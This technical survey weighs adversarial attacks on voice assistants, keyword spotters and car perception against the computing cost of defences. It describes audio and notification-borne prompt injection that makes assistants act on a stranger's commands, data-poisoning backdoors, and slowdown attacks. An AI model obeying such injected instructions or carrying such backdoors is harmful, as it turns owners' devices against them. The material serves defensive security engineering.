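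Some of these disguises closely resemble the garbled speech that Siri ignored in 2023. Liu and colleagues attribute the different outcome to better perception, since a model that can understand its owner in a noisy street can also recover a command that people nearby dismiss as noise. They confirmed selected attacks on a commercial phone with a built-in agent, the Doubao AI Smartphone, with human volunteers present. Of the recent studies, this one comes closest to a system-level success, though the team describes its physical tests as individual cases, not as estimates of success rates on other devices.

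### The car cabin and the smart speaker

Amazon and Google are moving their speakers to language-model assistants, and carmakers are adding them too. In a car, voice commands generally control navigation, calls, messages, entertainment and climate, but not steering or braking. What a smart speaker can do depends on what its owner has linked to it, which may include a door lock or a shopping account. A manufacturer should first check whether its language model receives sound or only a transcript, because AudioHijack, as published, needs a model that takes sound directly.

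Some assistants also remember preferences from one trip to the next. Wang, Kang and colleagues point out that in a shared car, an instruction stored by one person can affect the next driver. A single successful injection could therefore have a lasting effect, but few researchers have tested this with spoken attacks.

The scores below are estimates on the scale used earlier.

| Route to an unwanted command | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Opportunity | Equipment | Sum and feasibility |
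|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain command from a broadcast or a phone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1, high |
| Cloned voice of the owner | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 5, high |
| Disguised command under the user's speech | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 8, high |
| Altered recording, public weights | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9, high |
| Adversarial noise over the air, public weights | 4 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 18, medium |
| Altered recording, secret weights | 17 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 4 | 35, very low |

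The easiest attack is to play an ordinary voice command from another device. In 2017 a Burger King television advertisement asked Google's assistant about the Whopper, and Google Home speakers in viewers' homes answered. No model made an error, because the command was clear and nothing marked it as coming from a television. In a car, a passenger's phone could play such a command. The car's own radio would work less well, because cars usually subtract the sound they are playing from the microphone signal.

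Skills are third-party apps for smart speakers, and a malicious one can attack users without fooling the speech recogniser. In 2019 the Berlin firm Security Research Labs got harmless skills through Amazon's and Google's reviews and then changed them. Some kept listening after they appeared to have finished, and others asked for the owner's password. A malicious skill can reach many homes, and training the speech model to resist adversarial sounds does not stop it.

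Attackers can also use text. In June 2026 the security firm SafeBreach drew attention to instructions hidden in notifications. When an assistant reads or summarises a message, a stranger's words enter the same context as the owner's request, as the recording does in AudioHijack. The sender only has to make a notification appear, which requires no graphics card or knowledge of acoustics. By the dominance rule, an attacker therefore doesn't need AudioHijack against an assistant that reads messages and can act on them. The altered recording becomes relevant again if the manufacturer separates instructions from data in text but not in sound.

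### Detectors for sound events

Some audio products listen for events such as breaking glass, a smoke alarm or a siren. Many research systems for this task reuse public versions of CLAP, a model that places sounds and text descriptions in a common space where matching ones lie close together. Torp, Niyigaba and Breuer (2026), in *Concept-Based Adversarial Audio*, computed attacks using only CLAP and then tried them on systems they had never queried.

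One attack adds a small perturbation to an existing sound, while the other, ConceptAttack, generates a new sound. For example, it can generate a gunshot that people still recognise but that CLAP places near hammering. On a retrieval task using an independently trained model related to CLAP, ConceptAttack put the sound among the top ten results for the wrong description 52% of the time, compared with 6% for the perturbation attack. When its sounds were played outdoors and recorded on an iPhone, ConceptAttack's success rate against another research system was 18% to 19%. All these rates are for a wrong answer chosen by the attacker, and the tests did not include any commercial products.

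Generated sounds are more useful to someone who uploads audio to a moderated website than to a burglar. A burglar can't use ConceptAttack to hide the sound of a breaking window, because he can't choose how the glass sounds. Anyone who wants to set off a false alarm can play a recording of breaking glass. They would need a generated sound only if it had to seem innocent to people nearby. Such a false alarm would matter if the detector calls the police or makes a car pull over.

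### Backdoors planted during training

A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a trigger that the attacker chose before or during training. In *Pmeta-TLA*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in keyword spotters. Their trigger replaces a short piece of a spoken word with the same piece in another person's voice, which is harder to notice than a beep. The attacker adds the altered clips to the training data with the wrong label, and the model learns to associate that voice with that label.

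Altering 350 to 450 of the 65,000 training clips, or less than 0.7%, was enough to plant a backdoor in the four models. They gave the label the attacker chose for 97% to 99% of test clips containing the trigger. A more elaborate version of the attack planted three backdoors at once with similar success.

Huang and colleagues assume an attacker who can read and change the training data and control how the training runs. If a manufacturer records its own data and trains in-house, an attack that needs this access might score 4 + 6 + 7 + 10 + 0 = 27, or very low feasibility. If the manufacturer instead downloads a public dataset or a pretrained model, someone can tamper with it before it arrives. The knowledge score then drops from 7 to 0 and the opportunity score from 10 to perhaps 4, for a total of 14, or medium feasibility. The attacker must still get the trigger to the microphone, and Wang,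 Kang and colleagues report that physical tests of audio backdoors remain limited.

Wang, Kang and colleagues describe attacks in which a backdoor lies dormant in the full-precision model until the model is quantised to fit a small device, when the rounding activates it. A manufacturer that inspects a supplier's model only before quantising it could miss such a backdoor, so it should repeat its tests on the quantised version that goes into the product.

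## How much computation a defence may use

Many published defences run the model several times on altered copies of an input and compare the answers. A data centre can do this by using more servers, but a car or an earbud has to finish on the chip it was sold with. Its defence has to satisfy

sensor time + model time + defence time ≤ deadline.

The deadline depends on the product, and the other terms depend on the hardware.

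### The hardware

Microcontrollers are the smallest chips that run these models. MLCommons, the engineering consortium behind the MLPerf speed tests, reports that the devices in its MLPerf Tiny suite typically run at 10 to 250 MHz and draw less than 50 milliwatts. The networks they run usually occupy less than 100 kilobytes (MLCommons, 2025). Some earbuds and speakers instead use a dedicated audio processor, which does the same work much faster.

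Chips for cars vary far more. *MLPerf Automotive* (Shojaei, Djurdjevic and colleagues, 2025) gives a range of 5 to 1,000 trillion operations per second (TOPS) and power draws of tens to hundreds of watts. Mobileye's *EyeQ Chip* page lists 34 TOPS for the EyeQ6 High, and the company's systems use two to four of these chips. NVIDIA's *DRIVE AGX Developer Kits* page lists up to 254 TOPS for the Orin, and NVIDIA rates the newer Thor kit at up to 1,000 TOPS and 350 watts. Most cars will have much less computing power. Mobileye expects its small EyeQ6 Lite, built for a single front camera, to go into 46 million vehicles.

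Infotainment chips, which run the screens and often the voice assistant, are harder to compare. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* page says MLPerf Automotive covers them, but all three of its current tests are driving tasks. If the assistant is a language model, memory bandwidth may matter more than TOPS. A model with 7 billion parameters stored in 8 bits each occupies 7 gigabytes, and the chip has to read nearly all of it for each token (a word or part of a word) of a reply. NVIDIA gives bandwidths of 205 gigabytes per second for Orin and 273 for Thor, so each token takes at least 34 milliseconds on Orin and 26 on Thor. Thor has almost four times Orin's arithmetic rate but only a third more bandwidth. If the model used ten more tokens to check its own reply, the check would add at least a quarter of a second on either chip.

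The next table uses MLPerf measurements of single forward passes from Plumerai (2022), STMicroelectronics' *Latest MLPerf Tiny benchmark results* (2025), Syntiant and NVIDIA's *Jetson Benchmarks*. The last column includes the pass that the product needs even without a defence.

| Chip | Model | One pass | Time between inputs | Passes that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm Cortex-M4 microcontroller, 120 MHz | Keyword spotter | 72–144 ms | 20 ms | 0 |
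| STM32U3 microcontroller | Keyword spotter | about 21 ms | 20 ms | 0 |
| Syntiant Core 2 audio processor, low-energy setting | Keyword spotter | 4.4 ms | 20 ms | 4 |
| Syntiant Core 2 audio processor, fast setting | Keyword spotter | 1.5 ms | 20 ms | 13 |
| NVIDIA Jetson AGX Orin | RetinaNet, an object detector | 11.7 ms | 33.3 ms | 2 |
| NVIDIA Jetson AGX Orin | ResNet, an image classifier | 0.64 ms | 33.3 ms | 52 |

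The microcontrollers can still spot keywords if the product makes decisions less often. Their actual processing times will be somewhat longer than those measured in the earlier MLPerf Tiny tests, which extracted the sound's features on a separate computer.

### A camera and a keyword spotter

A camera that delivers 30 frames per second leaves 33 ms for each frame. Suppose the sensor takes 5 ms to deliver the image and the detector's forward pass takes 12 ms, about what RetinaNet needs on the Jetson. One extra pass brings the total to 5 + 12 + 12 = 29 ms, which leaves 4 ms for tracking and planning. Two extra passes would bring the total to 41 ms, so the defence can use only one.

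Better software can change this result. In an earlier MLPerf round, the same Jetson kit needed 19.4 ms for a RetinaNet pass, so two passes would not have fitted in the time available. A manufacturer should therefore optimise its main model before rejecting a defence as too slow. Sharper cameras make a defence harder to fit. Shojaei and colleagues test their detector on 8-megapixel images at 15 frames per second, a rate they considered achievable on current hardware.

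For the keyword spotter, memory may be a tighter limit than time. An earbud chip might have 256 kB of memory, with 120 kB used by audio buffers and wireless software. The MLPerf keyword spotter has 38,600 parameters, which take up 39 kB at 8 bits each, and it might need another 30 kB for intermediate results. Plumerai measured the code that runs it at 20 KiB with its own software and 104 KiB with the widely used TensorFlow Lite for Microcontrollers. With Plumerai's software, about 46 kB remain free, which is enough for a second model of the same size if the two run one at a time and share the same working memory. With TensorFlow Lite for Microcontrollers, even the first model doesn't fit. An independent speech recogniser with 10 million parameters would need about 40 times the chip's total memory.

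Time is less of a problem on an audio processor. Syntiant (2025) reports that its NDP120 is busy only about 2% of the time while listening for a wake word, which leaves room for other networks. This is the maker's own figure, but MLPerf's streaming test is designed to measure this spare capacity. A product team that plans to run a second model should check that there is enough spare capacity for it when choosing the chip.

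### Throughput and latency

Throughput is the number of inputs a system handles per second, and latency is how long it takes to answer each one. Adding processors can raise throughput without reducing latency. The unoptimised version of the exposure check by Domeke and colleagues took 109 ms per image. Four processors, each taking every fourth frame, could run it at 30 frames per second, but each answer would still arrive 109 ms after its frame. A car at 130 km/h travels 3.9 metres in that time.

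A single chip can also trade latency for throughput. On the Jetson, RetinaNet takes 11.7 ms to process one image, but the chip can process 149 images per second in groups, or one every 6.7 ms. How much grouping helps depends on the model. MLPerf's multi-stream test submits eight images together, and RetinaNet needs 82.9 ms for them, 7.1 times as long as for one. ResNet needs 2.2 ms, 3.4 times as long as for one, because one small image leaves much of the chip idle. Counting forward passes therefore overstates the time a defence adds on a small model and is about right for a large one.

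Throughput also limits how much computation a defence may use. Six cameras at 30 frames per second produce 180 images per second, more than the Jetson can process with RetinaNet even without a defence. The camera example has time for an extra pass only because that chip serves a single camera.

In audio, the deadline for an answer can be much longer than the time between decisions. The keyword spotter must process new sound every 20 ms, but MLPerf's streaming test accepts a detection up to one second after the wake word ends. A defence that runs only after a detection can use part of that second.

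### Slow frames, heat and battery life

A safety function has to be fast enough in its slowest cases, not just on average. The benchmark by Shojaei and colleagues scores chips by the latency that 99.9% of inputs stay within. At 30 frames per second, a chip that only just meets its deadline by this measure can still miss it once every 33 seconds. Busy scenes take longer because the detector's last step compares overlapping boxes and discards duplicates. None of the nine submissions in the benchmark's first round ran on a system with the safety functions required in production vehicles, which also slow it down somewhat. Carmakers therefore have to measure the slowest cases on their own computers, with the defence running.

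Heat can slow every pass. The Jetson's throughput with RetinaNet falls from 149 to 75 images per second when a power setting limits the whole system to about 22 watts. If a hot chip slowed by the same factor, the 12 ms network would take 24 ms and the extra pass would no longer fit in the time available. At 22 watts, each image takes about 0.3 joules, so one extra pass per frame adds up to 9 watts. That barely affects an electric car's range, but the computer's cooling has to remove the extra heat, even after the car has stood in the summer sun.

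In an earbud, battery life matters more than computing time. At its low-energy setting, Syntiant's processor uses 31.5 microjoules per pass, or 1.6 milliwatts at 50 passes per second. If a 0.2 watt-hour battery normally lasts six hours, running a second pass for every decision shortens battery life by about 16 minutes. Ten extra passes would still finish within 20 ms, but they would require the fast setting and cut battery life to about 3.6 hours.

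According to Shojaei and colleagues, passenger vehicles last 9 to 23 years, so a carmaker that wants to strengthen a defence later has to leave computing capacity free at the start.

### What each kind of defence costs

| Defence | Extra passes per input | Extra time, 12 ms detector | Extra time, 1.5 ms keyword spotter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second recognition of a filtered copy, for comparison | 1 | 12 ms | 1.5 ms |
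| Masking with k masks (here k = 6) | k to about k² | 72–432 ms | 9–54 ms |
| Smoothing by sampling N noisy copies (here N = 100) | N | 1.2 s | 150 ms |

Robust training adds attacked examples to the training data, so its extra computation happens before the product is sold. Masking covers a different part of the input in each copy. Some versions try pairs of masks when the answers disagree, so k masks can require on the order of k² passes. Smoothing adds random noise to copies of the input and takes a vote over the model's answers. The times assume that passes run one after another, and they exclude filtering.

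With a 12 ms detector at 30 frames per second, only the first two rows fit. The others may still fit on a smaller model in the same car. Suppose the detector finds a sign and a ResNet classifier then reads the cropped image. Classifying 36 masked copies in batches of eight would take about 11 ms, and the total, including sensor time, would be roughly 29 ms. This protects the classifier for one sign per frame, but it does not protect the detector.

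### Ways to economise

A product can run a computationally heavy defence only on inputs that a lighter check flags. If the check flags a fraction q of inputs and the defence needs N passes, the average is 1 + qN passes per input. With q = 1% and N = 10, this is 1.1 passes, so energy use and heat hardly rise. But a flagged frame still needs 11 passes, or 132 ms with the 12 ms detector, so the method doesn't help with a hard deadline. The check also limits the protection. The attention detector tested against AudioHijack caught 69% of adaptive attacks, so a second defence that ran only on its alarms would miss the other 31%.

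Running the defence before risky actions avoids that gap, because the action triggers it, not a guess about the input. A keyword spotter that decides every 20 ms makes 4.3 million decisions a day, but an assistant may unlock a door only a few times, and the owner can wait half a second for the lock. In a car, the time available depends on what the error would make the car do. Cruise control can wait a second before speeding up for a new 85 mph sign, but emergency braking can't wait for another check. The car should check speed increases thoroughly and limit checks on emergency braking to those that fit within the frame time.

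The defence can also reuse features that the main model has computed. If 9 of the detector's 12 ms go to layers that extract general features, a small additional output layer for the defence might take 3 ms instead of 12. It needs no network connection and sends no data off the device, though it can't start until the shared layers finish. However, a perturbation that corrupts the shared features may fool both outputs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate models.

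Running the defence in the cloud removes the limit on computation but adds a network delay, and the defence stops working if the connection drops. At 20 megabits per second, a three-second voice command (96 kB at 16,000 samples per second and 16 bits per sample) takes about 40 ms to send, while an uncompressed 8-megapixel colour image takes about 10 seconds. The cloud can therefore check a spoken request to unlock the house in time, but not a camera frame that may require the car to brake. Wireless transmission often uses much more energy than the computation it replaces, according to MLCommons, so an earbud may save no energy by offloading.

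How much privacy users lose when a defence runs on a server depends on what the device already sends. If a speaker sends each command to a server for transcription, a second check there discloses nothing new. Screening for false wake words on the server would mean uploading every sound, including the household's conversations.

### Attacks that use up the budget

Some adversarial examples delay a system's output without changing it. *SlowTrack* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack designed to slow down a car's tracking software. Detectors usually limit the number of boxes per frame, which limits how much false boxes can slow them down, but the tracker keeps a lost object's track for several frames in case the object reappears. The attack makes false boxes appear in one region of the image after another, so each batch creates new tracks while the tracker still holds the old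 ones.

If the detector allows up to D boxes and the tracker keeps each one for R frames, the tracker can hold R·D tracks. Comparing each track with up to D new boxes then takes up to R·D² comparisons. An ordinary scene with 20 objects needs about 400 comparisons, but with D = 300 and R = 30, the attack can force 2.7 million.

The attack delayed four perception systems by 0.6 to 4.1 seconds per frame on desktop graphics cards. The system closest to those in real vehicles took 1.1 seconds instead of its usual 20 ms or so, and a car at 50 km/h travels 15 metres in that time. Ma and colleagues then fed modelled delays into a driving simulator, where the vehicle crashed in 95% of 80 runs (the paper's introduction gives 70%) and never without an attack. They needed the detector's weights and changed the images digitally, and they say it is unclear whether the attack works in the physical world.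 *SlowPerception* (2024) projects the perturbation into real scenes. Perception took 2.5 seconds on average on recorded video filmed from the victim's viewpoint, but this doesn't show what a moving car would have done.

Changing the detector's confidence threshold reduced the number of false tracks but did not stop the attack. Ma and colleagues leave defences to future work. The obvious defence is a fixed limit on the total number of tracks. When the limit is reached, the software should keep tracks that are close or well established, because false boxes could otherwise push out a real pedestrian. Shortening the tracker's memory also helps, but it makes it easier for an attacker to hide an object for a few frames.

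Speech recognisers have a similar weakness if they write one token at a time until they produce an end marker. In *SlothSpeech*, Haque, Shah and colleagues (2023) computed perturbations that make this marker less likely. On one dataset, Speech2Text's average time rose from 218 ms to 8.7 seconds because it kept writing up to the researchers' limit of 1,001 tokens. OpenAI's Whisper took only 60% to 70% longer. Recognisers that produce a fixed number of tokens and then delete the surplus don't have this weakness. Haque and colleagues knew the models' weights and supplied the sounds as files.

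Limiting output length is a defence that takes little computation. Speech2Text needs roughly 9 ms per token, so a limit of 50 tokens for a short command would cap the time at about half a second. The limit is also useful without an attacker, since an unaltered recording in one of the three datasets also ran to 1,001 tokens. An attack on an assistant that runs in the cloud may harm someone other than the speaker's owner. *Never Stop Speaking* (2026), which studies endless output from speech language models, warns that such output can use up a shared server until it can't serve other customers.

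A defence that runs only on suspicious inputs gives attackers another way to slow the product down. For example, a conspicuous pattern on a van could trigger the 432 ms masking procedure in every frame, even if it doesn't fool the model. The manufacturer has to decide what the product does when the defence runs out of time. If it uses the unchecked answer, an attacker can bypass the defence by overloading it. If it refuses to act, an attacker can disable the function. Refusing is the better choice for a door lock, but a car needs a reduced mode, such as slowing down and asking the driver to take over. Engineers should measure the timing with the defence triggered on every input.

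## Training a small model to withstand attacks

Robust training does not increase the computing resources a product needs to run, but it takes longer than ordinary training and usually lowers clean accuracy (accuracy on unattacked inputs).

The standard method is adversarial training. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average cost low on the training examples. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the cost low even after an attacker has changed each example in the worst permitted way. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write this as

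min over θ of E[ max over ‖d‖ ≤ e of J(θ, x + d, y) ],

where θ stands for the weights, y is the correct label, and J, d and e are the cost, perturbation and budget from the first section. The inner maximum is an attack and the outer minimum is training. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so PGD stands in for it. To check that this is reasonable, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around single test images. The costs it reached were close together, with no outliers, so other gradient attacks probably won't find anything much worse.

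### One training step

For each batch of examples, the training program takes K steps of PGD and then updates the weights using the attacked examples and their correct labels.

We can illustrate the update with the three-weight classifier from the first section, which had weights (2, −3, 1) and a constant of −0.4. It gave the attacked stop sign x' = (0.4, 0.3, 0.2) a score of −0.3 and so misclassified it. With the usual loss, log(1 + exp(−score)), the update adds r(1 − p) times each input to that input's weight, and r(1 − p) to the constant. The learning rate is r, and p is the probability that the model assigns to "stop sign", which is 0.43 for this score. With r = 0.5, the weights become (2.11, −2.91, 1.06) and the constant becomes −0.11. The attacked sign now scores 0.07, so the model classifies it correctly.

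More than three quarters of that improvement came from the constant, which makes the classifier more likely to label any image "stop sign". In real training, attacked pictures of other objects counteract this change to the constant, and training has to produce weights that work for both stop signs and other objects.

Each attack step takes one forward and one backward pass, and so does the weight update. A training step with K attack steps therefore takes K + 1 pairs of passes instead of one. Mądry and colleagues used K = 7 for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, so a model that normally trains in a day would need about eight. The finished network differs from a normally trained one only in its weights, so it runs at the same speed.

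Using a single FGSM step would reduce the computation to twice that of ordinary training. But when the allowed perturbations were large, the network learned to handle the narrow set of examples that FGSM produces and had no resistance to PGD.

### What a small model gives up

The CIFAR-10 network in that study was ten times wider than the standard design. Its accuracy on clean images was 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. The adversarially trained network was 45.8% accurate against 20 steps of PGD with perturbations of up to 8/255. Transfer attacks reduced accuracy less, to 64.2% when the attack came from an independently trained copy and to 86.0% when it came from a copy trained only on clean images. Adversarial training may therefore help most against attackers who use a perturbation computed on somebody else's ordinarily trained model.

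A small network gains less from adversarial training because the task is harder than ordinary training. The network has to give the same answer throughout the permitted region around every training example, so the boundary between classes has to bend around all those regions. Mądry and colleagues trained digit-recognition networks of increasing size and found that small ones learned well from clean images but gave the same answer to every image when trained against PGD.

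Enlarging the model helps, but the defence then adds memory use and computation at run time. Doubling the number of channels in every layer roughly quadruples the weights and the arithmetic. The 39 kB keyword spotter from the previous section would grow to about 150 kB, more than the 136 kB left on the example earbud chip before counting any code. Another approach is distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. *VIC-KD* (2023) uses it to make keyword spotters more robust.

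In *David and Goliath*, Costa and Pinto (2024) measured the effect of adversarial training on three vision models small enough for microcontrollers. They trained each model in full precision (32 bits per number) and then quantised it to 8 bits. They computed the attacks on the full-precision version and applied them to the 8-bit version. Each cell gives the 8-bit model's accuracy, first without and then with adversarial training.

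| Task | Clean | AutoAttack, very small changes | Carlini–Wagner, larger changes allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 87.5% → 81.8% | 9.8% → 73.2% | 5.6% → 18.0% |
| Is a person in the picture? | 91.0% → 78.5% | 2.2% → 81.4% | 3.3% → 42.6% |
| Coffee plant diseases | 97.0% → 96.0% | 9.5% → 76.9% | 3.3% → 29.5% |

The person detector scores higher under AutoAttack than on clean images, probably because the two tests used different samples. The AutoAttack results are less impressive than they look, because on CIFAR-10 the attack changed each pixel by an average of less than one brightness level out of 255. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which could make larger changes when needed, still beat the trained models most of the time, though its perturbations had to be about twice as large to do so.

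The person detector's loss of 12.5 points of clean accuracy matters more to a carmaker than most attacks, because pedestrians cross in front of cars every day and attackers are rare. A manufacturer should accept such a loss only if neither a larger model nor training on smaller perturbations would avoid it.

Adversarial training may reduce accuracy less in keyword spotters than in other models. *Deep Spoken Keyword Spotting* (2021), a survey, reports that retraining one model on adversarial examples made with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) drastically reduced both its false alarms and its missed keywords. This is evidence that adversarial examples can serve as extra training data, but it doesn't show that the model would resist an attack.

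Adversarial training also protects only against the kind of perturbation used in it. Mądry and colleagues trained a digit-recognition network on perturbations of up to 0.3, and its accuracy fell sharply when perturbations were slightly larger. In *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses*, Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique (2025) found that training on adversarial patches lowered the success rate of an 8×8-pixel patch against a quantised model from 82% to 41%. But the rate was 71% when the patch was made for a bit-width not used in training. They propose varying the bit-width during training, which reduced attack success by up to 25% compared with earlier defences.

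### What rounding does to a perturbation

Nearly every model on a small chip is quantised, but quantisation alone is not a reliable defence because it can enlarge a perturbation as well as remove it. Suppose a layer rounds its values to the nearest 0.1, so that 0.52 becomes 0.5. If an attack raises the value by 0.02, to 0.54, it still rounds to 0.5 and the perturbation disappears. If the attack raises it by 0.04, to 0.56, it rounds to 0.6, and the change grows from 0.04 to 0.1. The next layer receives the larger change and may enlarge it again.

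Rounding also disrupts the attacker's search. The output of a rounding step is shaped like a staircase, with zero slope on each stair and no defined slope at the edges. When an attack estimates the gradient by making tiny changes to the input, the output often doesn't change. Costa and Pinto found that 70% of the estimated gradient entries were zero for the full-precision CIFAR-10 model and 88% for the 8-bit version. Zero entries don't show the attacker which way to change the input, but the model may be as easy to fool as before.

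Their results show both effects. Square Attack, which tries random square-shaped changes and keeps the useful ones, left the full-precision model with 6.1% accuracy and the 8-bit model with 82.3%. When they ran the attack on the full-precision model and tested the altered inputs on the 8-bit model, its accuracy was 29.9%. Most of the 8-bit model's apparent robustness therefore came from obstructing the attack's search. The gap between 6.1% and 29.9% may be real protection against very small changes.

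DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, also transferred badly and left the 8-bit model with 78.4% accuracy. An attacker can improve transfer by making each change somewhat larger than necessary.

Costa and Pinto also conclude that 8-bit models keep inputs further from the boundary between classes, but their transfer results count against this. They base the conclusion on attacks that use only the predicted label, which needed larger changes to succeed on 8-bit models. One of these attacks needed an average change of 1.38 on the 8-bit CIFAR-10 model (the square root of the summed squares of all pixel changes). The transferred Carlini–Wagner examples averaged 0.26 and left the model with 5.6% accuracy, so there were misclassified inputs much closer to the originals than the first attack found.

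### Attacks aimed at the compressed model

Two 2026 studies got around the effects of rounding in different ways. In *Breaking TinyML*, Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026) replaced a device's camera with a microcontroller that fed in images and read the predicted class from an output pin. They collected 50,000 predictions, which took between half an hour and 3.4 hours depending on the chip, and used them to train a substitute model without rounding. The substitute agreed with the 8-bit CIFAR-10 model on about 83% of images, and adversarial examples computed on the substitute with PGD also fooled the real model.

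In *AERIAL*, Rehman and Shafique (2026) built and attacked a simulation of the 8-bit model, designed to let gradients through. Their networks classify brain signals rather than images or sound, but are compact, like those used in embedded products. On an NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano, the real 8-bit models' classifications matched the simulation's for 95% to 98% of inputs, so the simulation was a reasonable substitute.

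| Model and attack | Full precision, attacked | 8-bit, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Square Attack on each version directly (Costa and Pinto) | 6.1% | 82.3% |
| CIFAR-10, Square Attack transferred from full precision (Costa and Pinto) | 6.1% | 29.9% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD on an extracted substitute (Huckelberry and colleagues) | 40.2% | 38.0% |
| Person detection, PGD on an extracted substitute (Huckelberry and colleagues) | 74.4% | 75.7% |
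| Brain signals, PGD on each version (Rehman and Shafique) | 22.8% | 22.6% |

In the last three rows, quantisation makes almost no difference. Huckelberry and colleagues call their attack specific to quantised hardware, but its examples worked equally well on the full-precision models. These results suggest that 8-bit models are about as vulnerable as any others once the attacker has a usable gradient.

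The person detector lost only about ten points of accuracy in this test. Huckelberry and colleagues suggest that a model with two classes is harder to fool. But AutoAttack cut the same kind of model's accuracy to 2.2% in tests by Costa and Pinto, who computed the attack on the exact full-precision version. The drop was probably small in the first test because the imitation was not close enough to the real model. An attacker who extracts the real weights will do much better than one who copies the model's behaviour. Copying also needs suitable images, and Huckelberry and colleagues used the model's own training data, which a manufacturer can keep private.

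Pruning removes the weights with the smallest magnitudes. When Rehman and Shafique removed half the weights in one network, its accuracy under attack rose from 22.8% to 23.6%. When they removed 70%, attacks hardly lowered its accuracy, but only because its accuracy on clean inputs had already fallen to 26%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four classes.

Pruning slightly weakened attacks transferred between versions of a network. Rehman and Shafique divide the accuracy lost to a transferred attack by the accuracy lost to a direct one, so a ratio of 1 means that both do equal damage. The ratio was 0.98 to 1.00 between full-precision and 8-bit versions of the two networks, and 0.90 to 0.96 between full-precision and half-pruned versions. An attacker who has only the uncompressed model from a public repository can therefore attack the compressed one in a product almost as well as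 someone who has the compressed model.

Adversarial patches still work after even harsher rounding, because they change pixels by large amounts. Guesmi and colleagues made patches on 32-bit models and tested them on 2-bit versions. The patches' success rate fell from 96% to 49% in one case and from 87% to 77% in another. A patch made on one architecture also worked more than 70% of the time on 2-bit versions of another.

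If a manufacturer uses adversarial training, the order of training and quantisation may matter. Guesmi and colleagues found that an adversarially trained model kept 62.9% accuracy under attack when they quantised it afterwards and 68.6% when training accounted for the rounding. Costa and Pinto lost less than one point of clean accuracy by quantising afterwards. The attack used by Guesmi and colleagues may have been weak, so their ranking of the two methods is more believable than their percentages. It lowered the full-precision model's accuracy by under four points, while an attack with about the same perturbation budget lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network from 87.3% to 45.8%.

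### Compressed audio networks and stochastic compression

The evidence on audio is older and less clear-cut. *Countering Acoustic Adversarial Attacks in Microphone-equipped Smart Home Devices* (Bhattacharya, Manousakas and colleagues, 2020) studied two tasks, recognising ten spoken commands such as "stop" and "go", and telling apart 19 kinds of surroundings such as a bus or a café. Under FGSM and PGD, error rates reached 100% at the larger budgets, even when the networks were compressed. At the smallest budget, 16-bit versions behaved like the originals, while 8-bit and 4-bit versions made more errors, possibly because they had lost capacity.

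Their defence starts from a common way to shrink a layer. It replaces the layer's table of weights W with a product of smaller tables,

W ≈ U · diag(s) · V,

where s is a short list of k numbers. A layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs has 65,536 weights. With k = 16, it needs only 2 × 256 × 16 + 16 = 8,208. Stochastic compression adds random noise to s, so that each forward pass uses a slightly different network, and averages the answers of several passes. Bhattacharya and colleagues combined this with adversarial training and rewarded the noisy versions for agreeing with one another. About three passes were enough for good accuracy. By the figures in the previous section, that fits on a dedicated audio processor but not on a slow microcontroller.

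When Bhattacharya and colleagues added the attacks digitally, the method protected against FGSM better than three earlier defences did. Its advantage against PGD shrank as the attack budget grew. They attribute part of the gain to randomness that makes the gradient hard to estimate. This should worry a defender, because an attacker who expects the noise can average the gradient over many noisy copies, just as expectation over transformation averages over camera angles.

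They also tested it over the air, with one loudspeaker playing commands and another playing the adversarial noise. In the 32 comparisons where any wrong answer counted as a success for the attacker, the defended network made fewer errors than the undefended one in 18, more in 13 and the same number in one. It did worst when the noise came from beside the microphone and the commands came from across the room, with error rates of 77% to 98%. Some of those errors would have happened anyway, because distant commands had error rates of 17% to 62% without an attack or defence. Attacks that aimed for one particular wrong command succeeded at most about a third of the time.

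The gains on audio files largely disappeared in the room, so these results don't show that stochastic compression protects a finished speaker. They are a reason to test any robustly trained keyword spotter with real loudspeakers.

### A guarantee by majority vote

Adversarial training gives no guarantee, because a stronger attack may succeed where PGD failed. Randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over noisy copies of the input, does give one. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how large a perturbation the vote can withstand. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the model gives the top answer with probability pA, no perturbation shorter than

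R = σ · Φ⁻¹(pA)

can change the vote. Length here means the square root of the summed squares of all the changes, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. With σ = 0.25 and pA = 0.99, the radius R is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58.

The noisy copies form a cloud around the input, and a perturbation moves the whole cloud. In the worst case, the boundary between two classes is flat and perpendicular to the direction the cloud moves. If 99% of the cloud is on the correct side, the boundary is 2.33 standard deviations from the centre. A perturbation of length 0.25 moves the cloud by one standard deviation and leaves 91% on the correct side. A perturbation of length 0.58 leaves half on the correct side, and a longer one can change the vote.

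The product can't measure pA exactly, so it has to estimate a lower limit from the votes. If all n copies agree, that limit is 0.001^(1/n) at 99.9% confidence. Reaching 0.99 then takes 688 copies, or 8.3 seconds with the 12 ms detector and one second with the 1.5 ms keyword spotter. It takes more copies if a few disagree. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per certificate, which took 110 seconds for one photograph on a desktop graphics card.

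Taking the vote without calculating a radius takes less computation, but the method has to abstain when the result is close. On photographs it abstained 12% of the time with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000, and an attacker can make it abstain more often. Even 100 copies are far too many to process for each camera frame. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) still lists the time needed as the method's main weakness. The time matters less for a rare spoken command, such as one to unlock a door.

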